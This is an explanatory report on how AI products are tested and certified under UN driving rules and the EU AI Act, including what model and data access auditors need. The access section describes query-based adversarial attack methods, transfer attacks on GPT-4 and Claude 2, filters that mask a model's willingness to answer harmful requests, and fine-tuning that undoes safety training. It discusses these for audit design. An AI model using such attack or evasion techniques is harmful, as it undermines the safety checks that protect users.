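A vehicle laboratory can't directly measure the most important outcome, which is how often a car kills people. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers do. A new version of the software would arguably have to repeat those miles.

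The new UN rules on automated driving therefore rely on several kinds of evidence. They come in two texts because countries regulate cars under two agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 applies to countries in the 1958 Agreement, where an authority in one country approves a type of vehicle and the others recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of the 1998 Agreement, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Carmakers had feared that cars built for one market could be barred from others, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

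Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a driverless shuttle bus. The authority has the manufacturer's safety management system audited, much like an audit for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. UN News (2026) describes this system as covering the full life cycle of automated driving. The audit shows whether the manufacturer can find and deal with hazards, but not whether the shuttle stops for a child.

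The manufacturer also writes a safety case, a set of claims, arguments and evidence meant to show that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". One claim might be that the shuttle, at up to 30 km/h, stops for anyone who steps out from between parked cars. The argument would explain why the sensors detect the person in time and why the brakes are strong enough. The evidence would come from simulation, test tracks and public roads.

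Each of these sources makes up for a weakness in the others. In simulation, the manufacturer can vary the child's speed, the light and the gap between the cars thousands of times, but the simulated brakes may be better than the real ones. On a track, engineers can test the real brakes with a dummy child, but only in a few dozen situations. On public roads, the car meets situations that nobody thought to simulate, but dangerous ones are rare, and testers can't create them by sending a child into the road.

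The simulation therefore has to be credible. If it predicts that the shuttle will stop 1.5 metres before the dummy, but on the track the shuttle stops only 0.4 metres before it, the thousands of simulated successes are poor evidence until someone explains the difference. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, lists an amendment from June 2026 under which manufacturers must document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool.

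Assessors can then run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission proposal that explains how they might choose the test situations. The choice depends on what the vehicle does, its safety case and its operational design domain, meaning the conditions it is designed to drive in. Assessors may also test at the edge of that domain or outside it. This is a good idea because a shuttle designed for dry roads will eventually encounter rain, and it should then stop safely.

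Outside tests may play only a small part, however. According to the UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria. The June amendment also clarifies that the global regulation's detailed rules for confirmatory track tests apply when such tests "are conducted or required", so an authority doesn't always have to test the shuttle on a track.

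The required level of safety is also open to interpretation. The vehicle should be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but drivers and national driving habits differ. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply this idea (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). A manufacturer could model a reference driver with, say, a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and show that the shuttle avoids every crash this driver would avoid. Or it could list what good drivers do, such as slowing down near a school, and show that the shuttle does the same. The two approaches may give different results for the same vehicle.

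Nessler and colleagues would probably object most to a proposal about the fall-back response, which is what happens when automated driving can't continue normally. The rules require sufficient tests of this response. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a Commission text from April 2026 removed references to user numbers and to statistical methods for choosing the sample size, and instead encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios. No formula can tell a manufacturer how many different situations exist. But dropping statistical methods for deciding how many people should try a take-over request seems a mistake, because that is an ordinary statistical question.

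### Concrete tests for a car park

The EU's rules for automated valet parking look much more like a conventional product test. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers cars that park themselves in a defined area at no more than 30 km/h. It amends *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles.

In one test, the assessors put an object in the car's path and check that the car stops, then remove it and check that the car continues. They repeat this behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps, and in the middle of a parking space, if the car park has such places. In another test, a moving object crosses in front of the car. The car must not hit anyone or anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can add situations.

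The manufacturer specifies the size of the "smallest relevant object", which the rules define as the smallest vulnerable road user that the car can detect and react to. A manufacturer that chose an adult would have an easier test than one that chose a crawling toddler. The authority could object, because the duty to avoid collisions covers all road users, but putting a minimum size in the rules would be simpler.

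Eight successful stops in eight places would also be weak statistical evidence. If the places were a random sample, the result would rule out only failure rates above about 31%. They are instead chosen to be difficult, and engineers can often explain why a car that stops behind a curve will also stop on a straight. That reasoning is more reliable for brakes than for a learned model, which may stop for a dummy in a red coat but not for one in a grey coat. A tester should therefore vary the dummy as well as the place.

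Parking is easier than city traffic because the speed is low and the area is limited, which probably explains why the Commission could specify concrete scenarios for it. The Commission also lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type for automated parking. That limit still applies to other fully automated vehicles under the small-series scheme.

### Where the UN rules stand

Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet, although news reports in June 2026 described both UN texts as adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries of the regulation on 30 July. It will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than one-fifth of them object by 30 January 2027.

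The global regulation doesn't bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency, each country is expected to start bringing all or part of it into national law, and has to explain in writing if it can't. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency began updating its own voluntary guidance in July, with comments open for a year. China told a UN meeting in January that its national rules would build on the global text but add more detailed provisions. The same shuttle could face different tests in different countries, even under rules meant to harmonise them.

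Under the 1958 Agreement, one country's approval counts in the others. Switzerland asked in January whether the rules on the competence of approval authorities also apply to authorities that only receive an approval. The United Kingdom replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This means not every country has to hire simulation experts. But a manufacturer may be able to look for a lenient authority, and the UN rules leave more to the authority's judgment than a fixed test would.

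Many older driving systems have separate parts for perception, prediction and steering, so a tester can examine each one. Newer "end-to-end" systems use one AI model for the whole task. In October 2026, Japan proposed reviewing the rules for such systems because it is hard to see how they reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. This weakens the argument in a safety case for why the vehicle is safe, so the case has to rely more on tests.

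Crashes are rare, so testers can also get more evidence by counting warning signs. Research that the Commission presented at the same meeting used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and the estimated time to a collision did so with an AUC of 0.832. These measures could help testers notice risky driving before anyone is hurt. But a shuttle that keeps its distance can still run a red light, so these measures can't replace the other tests.

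FIA, the international motoring federation, supports the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls them the start of a framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology". That seems right. The rules usefully make manufacturers assemble their evidence in a form that others can challenge, but they don't yet give authorities a common way to decide whether it is good enough.

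### How EU law sorts products and assessors

European law accounts for these differences partly by limiting which products each assessor may examine. A notified body that knows X-ray machines may know nothing about voice recognition. The European Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act added Annex XIV, which lists three groups of codes describing what a notified body is competent to assess.

- AIP codes refer to product laws, such as the one on medical devices.
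- AIB codes cover biometric systems, currently the only systems in Annex III that may need a notified body.
- AIH codes cover types of AI and the technologies behind them, whatever the product.

A body assessing Tarnwick's software would need the AIP code for medical devices and a suitable AIH code for the software's learned model. For the emotion-recognition program, it would need an AIB code instead of the AIP code. A body should therefore not get the full designation if it has long experience of medical devices but no staff who understand machine learning, or if its staff are AI specialists who have no experience with clinical evaluations.

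The codes make sense, but they describe the assessor and don't specify the test. Two bodies with the same codes could still ask Tarnwick for different sample sizes. If the Commission ever required outside assessment for hiring or credit systems, it would probably have to add codes, which it can do without a new law.

The law also distinguishes between uses of AI within one product. AI can become high-risk as a safety component, a term the 2026 amendments defined more narrowly. The European Parliament and Council explain that it doesn't cover systems meant only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety. The classifier that picks out damaged parcels would normally fall outside the definition. If the company used it to stop the belt when a worker's hand gets caught, it would become a safety component. The provider decides the intended purpose, so some might describe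 a safety function as a convenience. That shouldn't be enough to avoid the definition, because it also includes components whose failure endangers people.

### Machinery gets its own rules

The sector determines whether the AI Act's requirements apply directly to a product. Annex I of the Act divides product laws into two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to AI in Section A products, such as medical devices. Most of the Act doesn't apply to AI in Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, so a driverless shuttle doesn't need an assessment under Annex VII. Lawmakers are supposed to write similar requirements into the Section B sectors' own rules.

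The amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that match the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, data and accuracy, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules would have started to apply to these products. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the machinery standards on AI aren't available yet, but that the regulation's essential safety requirements still apply in full.

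The move is convenient for the maker of a robot arm that stops when someone comes close. The maker can deal with one law and one set of assessors, who already know how fast an arm must stop and how far away the worker has to be. Those assessors will probably ask whether the arm always stops before it reaches the worker, which is a better question than how accurate the person detector is. A general accuracy standard might never address whether the arm stops in time.

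However, the Commission still has to write the requirements, and they could be "consistent with" the AI Act without being identical to it. If they required only "suitable" data, where Article 10 requires representative data, a maker could train the arm on tall men in bright clothing and more easily defend that choice. If the Commission meets its deadline, there at least shouldn't be a period with no AI rules for new machines.

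Other sectors may follow machinery into Section B. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices there too. The amendments of July 2026 left them in Section A, so Tarnwick still has to plan for both laws.

### Common tests or sector tests?

One good reason for common tests is that they let buyers compare products. If one laboratory counts unreadable mammograms as misses and another leaves them out, a hospital can't compare two programs by their reports. A buyer of parcel sorters can face the same problem. The rules for drawing a sample, reporting uncertainty and keeping test data apart from training data are the same for both products. Letting test data leak into training data is also the same mistake in every sector, so testers who work out everything within their own sector may take years to discover what testers in another already know.

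Common rules also cover products that no sector's rules cover. CV sorters have no product law of their own, and without the AI Act nobody would have to test them as products before sale. Other products span more than one sector. A hospital robot, for example, might deliver medicines, recognise nurses by their faces and move among patients. A machinery expert would test whether it stops in time, and a biometrics laboratory would measure its false matches, but neither would necessarily check whether recognising a face delays the robot's braking.

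Common tests tend to measure what all products share, which may not matter much for any of them. A laboratory could add the same artificial noise to parcel photographs, mammograms and street scenes and report three robustness scores. Tarnwick's software might get an excellent score and still miss a third of the cancers in images from older scanners, because the difference between scanners doesn't resemble random noise. People who work in breast screening would think to test different scanners first.

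Sector experts can also better judge what counts as a correct answer and how serious each mistake is. The AI Act can't sensibly set one minimum accuracy for every product, so it leaves that choice to the provider. Sector rules make it possible to set a minimum, but they don't guarantee one, as the UN driving rules show. For example, an industry group could write "at most 1 in 10,000" for fingerprint readers, which nobody could have written for AI in general.

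The most sensible division is for all sectors to use the same test methods and for each sector to set its own cases, reference answers and limits. A general standard could contain the rules on sampling and confidence discussed earlier. The medical authorities could then decide which scanners to include and set the limit on missed cancers. The American rules for retinal software come fairly close to this, although the FDA had to write the statistical conditions into a rule for one kind of product.

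European lawmakers have told the Commission to ask the standards organisations for documents that build on both the AI Act's standards and those for particular products, so that a manufacturer doesn't have to run two nearly identical tests. The organisations can only write these documents once the AI Act's missing standards exist.

Giving sectors too much independence is politically risky. Every industry can argue that its products are special, and machinery makers have now done so successfully. If makers of medical devices and other products follow, the AI Act's detailed requirements will apply mainly to the uses in Annex III, where providers mostly assess themselves. The notified bodies with the most experience of product testing would then no longer work under the common rules, and the sectors would have one less reason to agree on methods.

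Article 2(13) offers a more limited way to deal with overlaps. It lets the Commission relax particular requirements where a product law in Section A already gives equivalent protection for health, safety or fundamental rights. The power covers the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include risk management with its tests, data, accuracy and quality management. For each relaxation, the Commission has to specify which systems and requirements it applies to, and under what conditions.

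This is better than moving whole sectors, because the Commission has to compare one requirement at a time. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where a product that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, as far as the two overlap. For medical devices, the Commission could plausibly decide that a good clinical evaluation already covers much of what Article 15 requires on accuracy. It would be harder to say the same of Article 10, because a clinical evaluation can show that software works on average in the intended patients without anyone checking where the training images came from or whom they left out.

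The word "equivalent" will therefore need a strict reading, because a product law may cover the same subject as the AI Act and still lead to a weaker test. Before it limits the duty to test against preset thresholds in a sector, for example, the Commission could check how many of ten recent files from that sector's notified bodies contain a threshold dated before the test. If only four do, the sector's law doesn't protect people equally well in practice.

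## What access to the model and the data does the tester need?

An assessor can read Tarnwick's file to find out whether the company fixed its threshold before the test. Somebody has to run the software to find out how many cancers it misses on older scanners. To find out whether a person could hide a tumour from the software by altering a few pixels, the tester may want the model's parameters, which Tarnwick would prefer not to share. The table lists six kinds of access, roughly in order of how much the provider gives away.

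| What the tester gets | Claims the tester can check | Claims that stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The provider fixed its threshold beforehand; the reported figures fit together | The software performs as the documents state |
| Queries (submitting inputs and seeing the final answers) | Error rates, overall and by group; performance on blurred or noisy images | No harmful change to an image exists; the test cases played no part in training |
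| Output probabilities | Answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time | The same as for queries, although attacks become easier to find |
| Test and training data | The labels are right; no patient appears in both sets; older scanners are represented | The model performs well |
| Parameters | No small change can remove a given alarm; further training doesn't bring out hidden abilities | The developers had good reasons for their choices |
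| The training process | The developers used the test data only once; the declared data produced this model | The finished model works on new patients |

The lower rows don't replace the upper ones. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) point out that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, settings and learning algorithm. A tester with all of Tarnwick's images who couldn't run the software might find wrong labels and duplicate patients but wouldn't know the software's sensitivity.

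Knowing how developers trained a system is also not enough to predict its effects. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking of posts gave an emotional reaction five times as much weight as a "like". Its data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. Cen and Alur suggest that an early look at the training objective might have made the company justify or drop the weighting. But nobody could have calculated from the weighting how much misinformation users would see.

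Seeing output probabilities requires only slightly more access than querying the system, and it is often useful. For example, nobody could have noticed the reconstructed emotion-recognition program's low confidence from its final answers alone.

### The case against relying on queries

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers miss too much if they can only submit inputs and read outputs. They call for rigorous audits to include white-box access and what they call outside-the-box access, meaning access to documents, data, code and the results of internal tests.

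Searching for attacks shows why parameters help. An attack program improves an altered image step by step, and at each step it needs to know how the penalty *L* would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. With queries and output probabilities, the tester can estimate this one pixel at a time:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)) / h

Here *h* is a small change in brightness and *eᵢ* picks out pixel *i*. A face image of 100 by 100 pixels needs 10,001 queries per step, so an attack of 50 steps needs about half a million. A tester who has the parameters can get all 10,000 values from one forward and one backward pass through the network, so 50 steps need 50 such pairs. More efficient query methods need far fewer than half a million queries, but they still rely on estimates. If the tester sees only final answers, the formula is almost useless, because a tiny change to one pixel hardly ever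 changes the answer.

Testers without the parameters can also develop an attack on a similar open model and try it on the product. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on the language models GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. If such an attack fails, that is especially weak evidence that the product can resist attacks, because the two models may have been too different.

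With queries alone, a tester also sees only how the product behaves as a whole. Suppose a chatbot refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test. A filter in front of the model may have blocked every one, while the model itself would have answered most of them. Users are safe as long as the filter works, but someone who words a harmful request to get past it would probably get an answer. A tester who could switch the filter off would quickly discover this.

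Casper and colleagues also think that internal access gives better evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor is concerned that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. An auditor who can only query the model has to compare pairs of answers, but one with access to its internal values can train a small classifier to guess from them which kind of user is writing. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably lacks the information it would need to tailor its answers to the user's politics, though a better classifier might still find it. If the classifier succeeds, the model may still not be sycophantic, because it can encode a user's politics without acting on them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

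Further training can reveal abilities that a developer tried to remove. A small number of harmful examples can undo much of a large language model's safety training. This matters for a chatbot that customers may train on their own data or whose parameters might leak, but hardly at all for mammography software that hospitals can't retrain.

### What queries can settle

Cen and Alur, writing partly in reply, call query access the minimum for a meaningful audit but accept that it isn't always enough, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur liken querying a model to crash-testing a car, and having access to its parameters to inspecting every component as well. Crash tests are practical because the same test works on every make of car, even after the manufacturer redesigns the engine. Similarly, a laboratory could run one set of mammograms through ten competing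 programs without knowing how any of them works.

Cen and Alur's main example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires an independent bias audit of hiring software. The audit compares how often the software selects applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups. Because the law is about outcomes, an auditor with suitable applications can estimate these selection rates by querying the software, and Cen and Alur doubt that the auditor would need stronger access than that.

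If the tester samples cases at random from a defined application domain, 299 cases without an error can support a 1% limit on the error rate, whatever happens inside the system. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without additional assumptions, but random sampling supplies the assumption here. Their argument is much stronger against worst-case claims, such as "no small change to this image removes the alarm". A random sample can't support such a claim, because an attacker doesn't choose images at random.

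For most products, the purpose of the test should determine what access the tester gets. Tarnwick's buyers mainly want to know how many cancers the software finds among their patients, and a tester can measure that by querying it. A border authority that buys face recognition also has to worry about travellers who want to fool the system, so it has good reason to want a tester who has access to the model's parameters.

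Companies object to deeper access because it could expose trade secrets. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify performance than reading source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google was largely right about average performance, since reading code reveals little about sensitivity, but it overstated the point by saying "always". The concern about trade secrets is reasonable. Cen and Alur note that greater access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system, and they consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable secret. Leaked parameters would also help criminals prepare attacks.

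### Access, assurance and cost

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed proposal for matching auditors' access to the confidence an audit is meant to provide. It defines four assurance levels for audits of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI. The audits cover the whole company as well as its AI systems.

- At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks or months querying several versions of a system. They see output probabilities and can switch safety filters off. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but they mostly have to take the company's word for everything else. The estimated cost is $300,000 to $600,000.
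- At level 2, they work for months with some of the model's internal values, samples of the training logs, part of the training data and interviews with staff. They repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examine is the one in use. This can expose cherry-picked results, but not problems in areas they didn't sample. It might cost $1 million or more.
- At level 3, they have the parameters and the training data for years, and records of computing power that could reveal an undisclosed training run. This could cost several million dollars a year.
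- At level 4, they assume that the company may be actively deceiving them, and they inspect the hardware too. Brundage and colleagues consider this level infeasible today.

They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Even level 1 would cost several times the Commission's estimate of the added compliance costs for a high-risk system, so nobody should expect it for an ordinary CV sorter. But a mammography program is far easier to test than a general-purpose chatbot, because it takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer.

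Product testers could routinely state their level of access along with the result, which Casper and colleagues also call for. "No successful attack found" is weak evidence if the testers had 1,000 queries and much stronger evidence if they had the model's parameters and a month. A buyer can't tell what access the testers had unless the test report states it.

### The order of access in Annex VII

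European law uses a different order, in which a notified body gets access to the data before the model. Under point 4.3 of Annex VII of the AI Act, the body gets full access to the training, validation and test data, where this is relevant and only as far as its task requires. The provider may arrange this access remotely, for example through a programming interface, with security safeguards. Point 4.4 covers further tests, by the provider or by the body itself. The body can get access to the "training and trained models", including the relevant parameters, only under point 4.5. It must need this access to assess conformity, must have exhausted all other reasonable means without success, and must give reasons for its request. The access is also subject to the law on trade secrets and intellectual property.

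Annex VII doesn't mention queries. Point 4.5, which allows access to the trained model only as a last resort, is better read as applying only to looking inside the model. Assessors could then ask for output probabilities as part of an ordinary test. A provider might argue that running the model also counts as access, but point 4.4 would then have little effect, since nobody can test a system without running it.

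An assessor can see the data, such as thousands of women's mammograms, more easily than the model's parameters. Article 10 sets requirements for the data themselves, so somebody has to be able to examine them. No article sets requirements for the parameters, which matter only as evidence of something else, such as robustness. This order of access works well for claims about accuracy, because the body can check the data, run the software on new cases and reach a decision without opening the model.

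The order works much less well for testing resistance to attack. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand inputs crafted to cause mistakes. Suppose a notified body assesses a system that identifies faces in a crowd. Read literally, point 4.5 requires the body to work through the documents, the provider's attacks and its own query attacks before it may ask for the parameters, even though it knows that failed query attacks prove little. Querying also can't produce a mathematical proof that small changes won't alter a match, if the body wants one.

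A method that can't answer the question is arguably not a "reasonable" means of answering it, so the body shouldn't have to try it first. A provider could reply that another means remains, because point 4.4 lets the body ask the provider to run a strong attack. But then the result depends on the provider's effort, and a weak attack makes a product look robust. It would be better for the body to write the attack program and for the provider to run it on its own computers and return the results. That way, the parameters never leave the provider, and the body decides how strong the attack is.

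Providers may also offer their parameters without being asked. According to Cen and Alur, a provider gains nothing by disclosing more if the auditor presumes that the system complies until the evidence shows otherwise, but benefits from every useful piece of evidence if the auditor presumes the opposite. An application for a certificate is closer to the second situation, since the body may issue one only if the system meets the requirements. A face-recognition company with a robust model could therefore save months by sharing its parameters early.

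Notified bodies seem unsure which power would give them access to source code. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the association of European notified bodies for medical devices, cites Article 74(13) for access when tests and audits aren't enough. But that article gives the power to market surveillance authorities. Point 4.5 covers models and parameters but doesn't mention source code, so a notified body that wants to read the training code would probably have to request it as further evidence under point 4.4.

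### Testing without handing everything over

Testers and providers can use several arrangements to limit what each side learns. They differ mainly in whose computer runs the test.

| Arrangement | What the provider keeps from the tester | What the tester keeps from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | A copy to take away | Little, if the tester uses the provider's computers |
| Remote interface | The parameters | Nothing that the tester submits |
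| Tests developed on a mock model | The real model and data | Little, since the provider receives the test program |
| Container at the test body | The source code, and the parameters if encryption holds | The test cases and the result for each case |
| Secure enclave | The parameters | The test cases |

In an on-site inspection, the tester works at the provider's premises and can use the model's parameters without copying them. Casper and colleagues compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear facilities. Access could also follow the practice in company takeovers, where the parties set up a "clean room", an isolated environment for confidential files that only people who take no part in competing business decisions may enter.

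With a remote interface, the model stays on the provider's server. A simple interface returns only answers, but a research interface can also run the tester's own programs on the model's internal values, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. The provider has to choose carefully what such an interface returns, because someone could use the results to work out the model's parameters and, with enough requests, rebuild the model. For example, if an internal value is 2 and its product with a parameter is 0.6, the parameter must be 0.3. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure in which a provider can object to a particular request and somebody rules on the dispute.

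Testers can also develop their programs on a mock model with mock data, then send the programs to the provider to run on the real model and data. This works well for checking data, because the tester never handles patient records. But a test that runs on invented records may fail on real ones, and the tester then has to correct it without direct access to those records.

The provider delivers its software in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run on another computer, and the test body runs it on its own machines. The body has to disconnect those machines from the internet, or the software could send the test images back to the provider. It should also record a digital fingerprint of the package, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that others can later check whether the provider sells the version that passed. The risk for the provider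 is that the test body holds a copy of its product.

A secure enclave is designed to protect both the provider's model and the laboratory's test cases. It is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted during use, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The provider encrypts the model, the laboratory encrypts the test cases, and both agree on the program that will compare outputs with correct answers. The chip then issues a signed statement showing which program it has loaded, and both sides check this statement before sending their keys. When the program finishes, only the agreed results leave the enclave. Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested such a set-up with software from the non-profit OpenMined, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

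Contracts have to cover the risks that technical safeguards can't. Financial auditors routinely see sensitive figures under confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire those employees. This is plausible for a large AI laboratory. A notified body that assesses Tarnwick in March and its main rival in April poses a different risk, and Tarnwick could reasonably ask it to use separate teams.

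### Keeping the test cases secret

On-site testing and remote interfaces protect the provider best, but they also let it see the test cases. It can then train on those cases or adjust its threshold until it gets the score it needs. For example, if earlier versions of the software missed 20 tumours in the test set, the next version could find those 20 and be no better on other patients.

Since 2024, German rules have allowed lung cancer screening of heavy smokers with low-dose CT if radiologists use software to help read the scans. Manufacturers choose their own test data, so a clinic can hardly compare their products. In *Anforderungen an die Qualitätssicherung von KI-Modellen für die Lungenkrebs-Früherkennung*, Hahn, May and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a shared reference dataset held by authorised test bodies. Manufacturers would deliver their software in containers and could first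 try out the connection in a practice environment. Some of the data would be public, for research and preliminary tests, and kept strictly separate from the secret test cases.

The proposal takes four rules from guidance that the FDA issued in 2022.

- The test body draws the cases for each test at random from a larger collection.
- It limits how often it uses any one case.
- Only summary results, such as sensitivity and specificity, leave the test environment.
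- A log records who had access to the data, the test conditions and the results.

A hypothetical example shows the drawbacks of the first two rules. Suppose the collection contains 2,000 cancers and each test draws 400 of them. A given cancer has a 20% chance of appearing in one test, but a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of appearing at least once in five independent draws. If the body may use each cancer only twice, the collection is enough for at most ten tests, so ten manufacturers with one new version a year would use it up in a year. Counting uses separately for each manufacturer would probably be better, since one company learns nothing when another company's software processes a case. Each manufacturer could then have five tests without its software being tested on the same cancer twice.

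Summary results can still reveal too much when a group is small. If the report gives the sensitivity for women under 50 and the sample contains two such women with cancer, the manufacturer learns almost exactly how its software classified each of them. The rule also makes it harder for honest companies to fix software that fails, because their engineers will want to see the tumours it missed and an average doesn't help them much. The test body could release some of the missed cases and retire them from the collection.

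Hahn and colleagues also want to use artificial nodules of exactly known size, either physical objects that go through the scanner or simulated ones inserted into a healthy person's scan. These nodules are mainly for checking volume measurements, since nobody knows the true volume of a nodule in a living patient. A test body could presumably also generate new simulated nodules for every test, so they wouldn't become less useful through reuse. Artificial nodules can't replace real cancers in a detection test, though, because software that finds simulated nodules might miss real ones.

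Building and updating such a collection is expensive. The proposal is to fund it with public money and contributions from manufacturers, possibly with a fee for each test run to deter companies that aren't serious. A fee would also discourage manufacturers from submitting version after version until one passes by luck.

Team-NB warns that notified bodies have no easy way to obtain independent test data. Good medical datasets are scarce, so a notified body may end up with images that the manufacturer has already used for training. The European Health Data Space, an EU framework for sharing health data, should partly help, but Team-NB expected it to arrive after the high-risk rules took effect. Lawmakers have since postponed those rules for medical devices by a year.

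Team-NB also stresses that its members will concentrate on quality management systems and technical documentation, and that further tests aren't required by default. That is a fair description of the law, but the lack of data could easily influence Team-NB's judgement. A body without its own mammograms has a practical reason to accept the provider's tests. Publicly funded collections, along the lines of the lung-cancer proposal, would remove that reason.

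### When someone else owns the model

Annex VII is written as if the provider has the model and the data. Suppose a company sells a tool that recognises emotions in voices, built on another firm's speech model. The company can usually show a notified body only the data it used for further training, because it doesn't have the other firm's training data. If it uses the speech model over the internet, it can't give access to the parameters either, because it doesn't have them.

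Article 25(4) of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, requires the company and its supplier to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other assistance the company needs to comply with the Act. The paragraph exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. If the model is open, the notified body can at least download the parameters and run attacks on them, though it may still lack the training data.

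Paragraph 2 covers cases where someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general chatbot to assess job applicants. The original provider must then supply sufficient technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could be enough. That is fair if the firm really doesn't want such customers, who then know to look elsewhere. It would be less fair if the firm kept the sentence in its terms while selling to companies that it knew were ignoring it.

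Paragraph 4 leaves the details of the written agreement to the two parties, and a company with ten employees will have little power to negotiate with one of the largest AI developers. It should at least make sure that the agreement mentions notified bodies, since a standard confidentiality clause might otherwise stop it from passing on what it receives. It would be better for the supplier to deal with the notified body directly, so that the body could examine the speech model without the customer learning the supplier's secrets.

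If the supplier refuses access, the notified body can still test the finished tool on its own recordings. This may answer most questions about accuracy, but not questions about the original training data. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without adequate justification. For a notified body, that would mean refusing the certificate if the missing evidence is essential. This is hard on the small company, which did nothing wrong. But if assessors excused the missing evidence, providers could avoid scrutiny of their training data by buying the model from someone else.

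### Sensitive data that other parties may not see

A second gap concerns access to data collected to check for bias. Suppose Tarnwick wants to know whether its software misses more cancers in women of a particular ethnic origin. The hospitals' images don't come with the patients' ethnic origin, so Tarnwick collects it for 1,000 women under Article 4a, which permits the use of sensitive data to find and correct bias. One condition is that the data are not "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". On a plain reading, a notified body is another party, yet point 4.3 entitles it to full access to the data sets.

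The conflict doesn't affect the mammograms, which are also sensitive data but are held by Tarnwick on a different legal basis. One could argue that point 4.3 covers only training, validation and test data, and that a list of ethnic origins for a separate bias check is none of these. That would avoid the contradiction, but the assessor still couldn't check the bias analysis. Assessors might also qualify under a neighbouring condition, which limits access to authorised persons with confidentiality obligations, but the ban on access by other parties makes this reading hard to defend. The 2026 amendments did not settle the question.

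Tarnwick must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends first. By the time the notified body arrives, only Tarnwick's own report may be left. Tarnwick could argue that the correction isn't complete until an assessor has accepted it, but a data protection authority might disagree.

The mock-data arrangement looks like the best solution. The notified body writes the analysis program and tests it on invented records with known answers. Tarnwick then runs it on the real data and returns only group totals, for example that the software found 82 of 100 cancers in one group and 69 of 100 in another. The body can be fairly sure that the calculation is right without seeing any woman's ethnic origin, but it can't check whether Tarnwick recorded the origins correctly.

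A notified body could instead test with its own volunteers, but it would need enough volunteers with cancer in every group it wants to compare. It would also need a legal basis other than Article 4a, such as each volunteer's explicit consent, because the article's permission is for providers and organisations that use AI systems and doesn't mention notified bodies.

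## How long does a test result stay valid?

Suppose a notified body has all the access it needs, and Tarnwick's software passes its test in March. In June Tarnwick retrains the model on more images, and in September one of the hospitals buys new scanners. The test report still gives a sensitivity of 81%, but the hospitals now use a different model, and one of them uses it on different images. Schweighofer and colleagues write that the result of a statistical test holds only for the set of parameters tested and does not transfer to an updated model.

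### What identifies a version

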